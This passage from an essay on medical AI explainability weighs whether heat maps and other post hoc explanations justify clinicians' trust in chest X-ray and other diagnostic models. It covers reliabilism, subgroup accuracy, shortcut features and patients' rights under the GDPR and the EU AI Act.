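London argued in 2019 that test results may justify an output even if explanations cannot. Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, such as acetaminophen and metformin, because they work. London would hold AI to the same standard as other medical interventions, preferably by testing it in randomized trials.

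His best argument draws on cases where plausible medical reasons proved wrong. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he describes how doctors long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. Another article in their review describes drugs that doctors used to prevent irregular heartbeats after repeated heart attacks. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. In both cases, doctors had an explanation that made medical sense, which is more than a heat map provides, but the treatment left their patients worse off.

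Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related view called computational reliabilism. As Grote describes it, a clinician's belief in a model's output can be justified by four kinds of support:

- verification and validation of the model
- analysis of its robustness
- its history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

Grote finds these conditions sensible but vague, because they do not specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. He also criticizes the formal definition, under which a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If the old model was right 50% of the time, a new one that is right 55% of the time could count as reliable.

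Reliabilists reject the premise that justification depends on whether the influential features are good grounds. They think it depends on how well the process has performed, whatever features it used. But they can still accept the argument's conclusion, because a heat map does not show past performance either.

Their view also fits how doctors use other products. Babic and colleagues observe that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. These physicians still have good reason to trust the drug, because a regulator approved it and other experts continue to examine it. For AI, though, the evidence behind an approval may be thin. When Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021, manufacturers had brought most AI devices to the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

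### From the average to this patient

A good trial result may not carry over to another hospital. Grote argues that this is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a change of camera, labelling practice or patient population can seriously impair a model, even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade.

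Averages can mislead within a hospital too. Suppose 80% of a network's flags have been correct, but its record depends on the scanner:

| Radiographs | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Portable scanner | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

For a patient whose image came from the portable scanner, 35% is a much better guide than 80%. This patient may also be over 80 years old and have a pacemaker. Each narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases. If 8 of 10 flags in a small group were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much help.

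Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Two networks could each be right on 95 of 100 radiographs, one with five false alarms and the other with five missed cases of pneumothorax. A doctor would want to treat their outputs very differently.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are problems with a model's quality and training data, which people can examine without an explanation of each output. A clinician can compare a patient's age and ethnicity with those of the patients in the training data, much as they would with the participants in a drug trial.

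This is a good answer for differences that someone has recorded, but it would not have helped with the metal token in the NIH radiographs, because no description of the patients would have mentioned the token. A developer who sees a heat map highlight a token or a printed marker has a reason to check how well the network performs on images with and without it. Reliabilists can accept this use of explanations.

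### Justifying the doctor's decision

Hatherley and colleagues think critics of post hoc explanations have set the wrong standard. People rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match the mental process behind the judgement either. In their view, a post hoc explanation can help a doctor make a better decision, or give evidence for that decision, without reproducing the network's reasoning.

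Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of an AI. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI provided heat maps than when it was a black box. Those given explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. A useful explanation should have both effects, so this pattern is better evidence of usefulness than higher accuracy alone. The result is among the more favourable in a mixed literature, and Hatherley and colleagues say more research is needed on when the benefit occurs.

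A heat map could help by directing attention. Suppose a radiologist looks where the map is red and finds a small nodule they would otherwise have missed. They are justified in believing the nodule is there because they can see it on the film. But the map would have been just as useful if it had marked the nodule by accident, so its usefulness is little evidence that the network's flag was justified.

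Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors can use an explanation to predict how the output would change with different inputs, and so gain some causal understanding of the model. They compare explanations with idealized scientific models, which are literally false but still help people understand the world. The comparison is reasonable, but scientists know roughly where an idealization such as the ideal gas law breaks down. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that predictions about how the output would change can be no better than guesses unless the user knows more about the model. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) similarly argues that every technology has failure modes and can still be useful if people know about them and can counter them. But a doctor with a single heat map usually cannot tell whether it is one of the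 failures.

Their paper gives an example of a good reason that was not the real one. A manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is worried about losing influence. The lack of money may justify the rejection, but finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Likewise, if a network flags pneumonia because of a scanner marker while its explanation points to a real opacity, the doctor has a good reason to suspect pneumonia but would be wrong to expect the flag to disappear once the opacity clears.

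Hatherley and colleagues would strengthen the evidence by combining post hoc explanations with what others have called institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, their design choices, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Hatherley and colleagues would also tell doctors about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points. Together, these could give a doctor a strong case for acting on a flag, but most of that case would come from the information added to the post hoc explanations.

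Critics also worry that AI explanations make people overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations do this too, and that it is unclear why AI should meet a higher standard. They also propose safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. One reason for a higher standard is that a doctor can ask a colleague what a region shows and what else it might be, which is impossible with a heat map.

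### How much explanation a decision needs

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, argues for both validation and post hoc explanations, with more explanation required when the stakes are high. In her example, an accurate, validated system ranks the treatments for a breast cancer patient and recommends removing both breasts. In her view, if the physician does not know how the system reached this recommendation, the physician cannot discuss it properly and the patient cannot give informed consent.

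Gerdes's low-stakes example is a real algorithm that a Copenhagen hospital uses to score knee images for osteoarthritis and decide who gets an MRI scan. Patients without osteoarthritis are scanned immediately, and the others go on to further consultations, in line with Danish clinical guidelines. Gerdes thinks that neither the radiologist nor the patient needs an explanation of the individual score. In her view, it is enough to know that the algorithm follows the guidelines and that experts have certified it and monitor its performance. The radiologist does need to understand how the algorithm was trained, because it cannot recognize exceptions, such as a patient with a broken leg who needs the scan even if the knee has osteoarthritis.

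The breast cancer case is a strong argument that accuracy alone is not enough for some decisions, but a weaker argument for post hoc explanations. A list of influential features might let the physician check that the system had the right facts about the patient. However, the patient would also want to know how the likely results of surgery compare with those of the other treatments, and that information has to come from studies of patients.

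Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are not necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision and the AI is only one source of information. They argue that a clinician with other relevant knowledge can weigh a treatment recommendation against it without an explanation, while a clinician with no such knowledge could not assess an explanation, which makes it useless.

The dilemma leaves out partial knowledge. A doctor may be unable to tell whether a faint opacity is pneumonia and still know that a scanner marker is not a sign of it. An explanation showing that the model relied on the marker would be useful to that doctor.

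They also compare black boxes with clinical practice guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors use such recommendations without following them blindly, so they could treat an AI's output the same way. This is a good reply to the fear that doctors will have to obey a machine they cannot question. But guidelines, like MYCIN's rules, were written by people who can be asked for their reasons, and a network's weights were not.

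Their argument about performance is mathematical. Let $A$ be the set of all algorithms for a task, $E$ the explainable ones among them, and $P(m)$ the performance of algorithm $m$. Since $E$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{m\in E}P(m)\le\max_{m\in A}P(m)$$

Requiring explainability narrows the choice of models, so it can never improve the best possible performance and may reduce it. But a hospital chooses among the models that developers have built, and the best of those may well be explainable. This argument also does not count against heat maps, because adding one to a network leaves its predictions unchanged.

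Grote prefers models that developers make partly interpretable from the start. He discusses a mammography network by Barnett and colleagues that compares the edge of a lesion with learned examples. Radiologists had outlined lesion edges on some of the training images, and training penalized the network for using irrelevant parts of an image. The network reached an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists in the study.

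Grote's main argument is that a model that is excellent under some conditions can go badly wrong under others, so in medicine he would rather have one whose performance is stable and whose workings people understand reasonably well. If the model relies on recognized signs of disease, clinicians also have a better idea of when to overrule it. He admits that much of this still needs evidence. It was unclear how the mammography network compared with an unconstrained one, or whether it would reduce diagnostic errors. The network also shares the weaknesses of other prototype networks.

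### Who is asking

These positions conflict less once it is clear whose question each one addresses. Grote places himself among the pragmatists, a group in which he includes the philosopher Carlos Zednik. Pragmatists consider a model's opacity a problem only when it prevents someone from achieving a purpose, so they start by asking who needs to know something and what for. For a chest X-ray network, that suggests roughly this division:

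| Person | Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the network rely on a shortcut? | Heat maps of many images, then experiments that change the suspected feature |
| Hospital manager | Does it work on our patients? | Tests on local radiographs, with separate results for important groups |
| Doctor | Should I act on this flag? | The film, the patient's history and the network's record on similar cases, with a map as a pointer |
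| Patient | What part did the AI play, and can I challenge the result? | An account from the doctor of the AI's role, accuracy and limits |

Babic and colleagues make an exception to their criticism for work like the developer's, in which researchers use approximations of a black box to generate testable hypotheses.

Gerdes discusses a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm to give patients a right to contest an AI diagnosis. It would entitle them to information about the health data used, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes doubts that most patients could judge whether a dataset had been prepared properly, for example, and thinks the framework would better suit the experts who assess such systems. Grote thinks doctors should give patients general information about the model, because interpreting a technical explanation puts too much of a burden on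 patients.

Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. For this system they would require an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because people should know in advance how the decision will be made. Accurate predictions would not show whether the rule for allocating the machines was fair.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether this gives people a right to have an individual decision explained because, as Blackman and Veerapen report, the wording that explicitly mentions such a right appears only in a non-binding part of the regulation.

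Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could answer truthfully without showing that the AI's output was justified. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Most chest X-ray tools would fall outside it, because ordinary diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead. The right was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the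 duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is debatable whether the delay also covers the right to an explanation.
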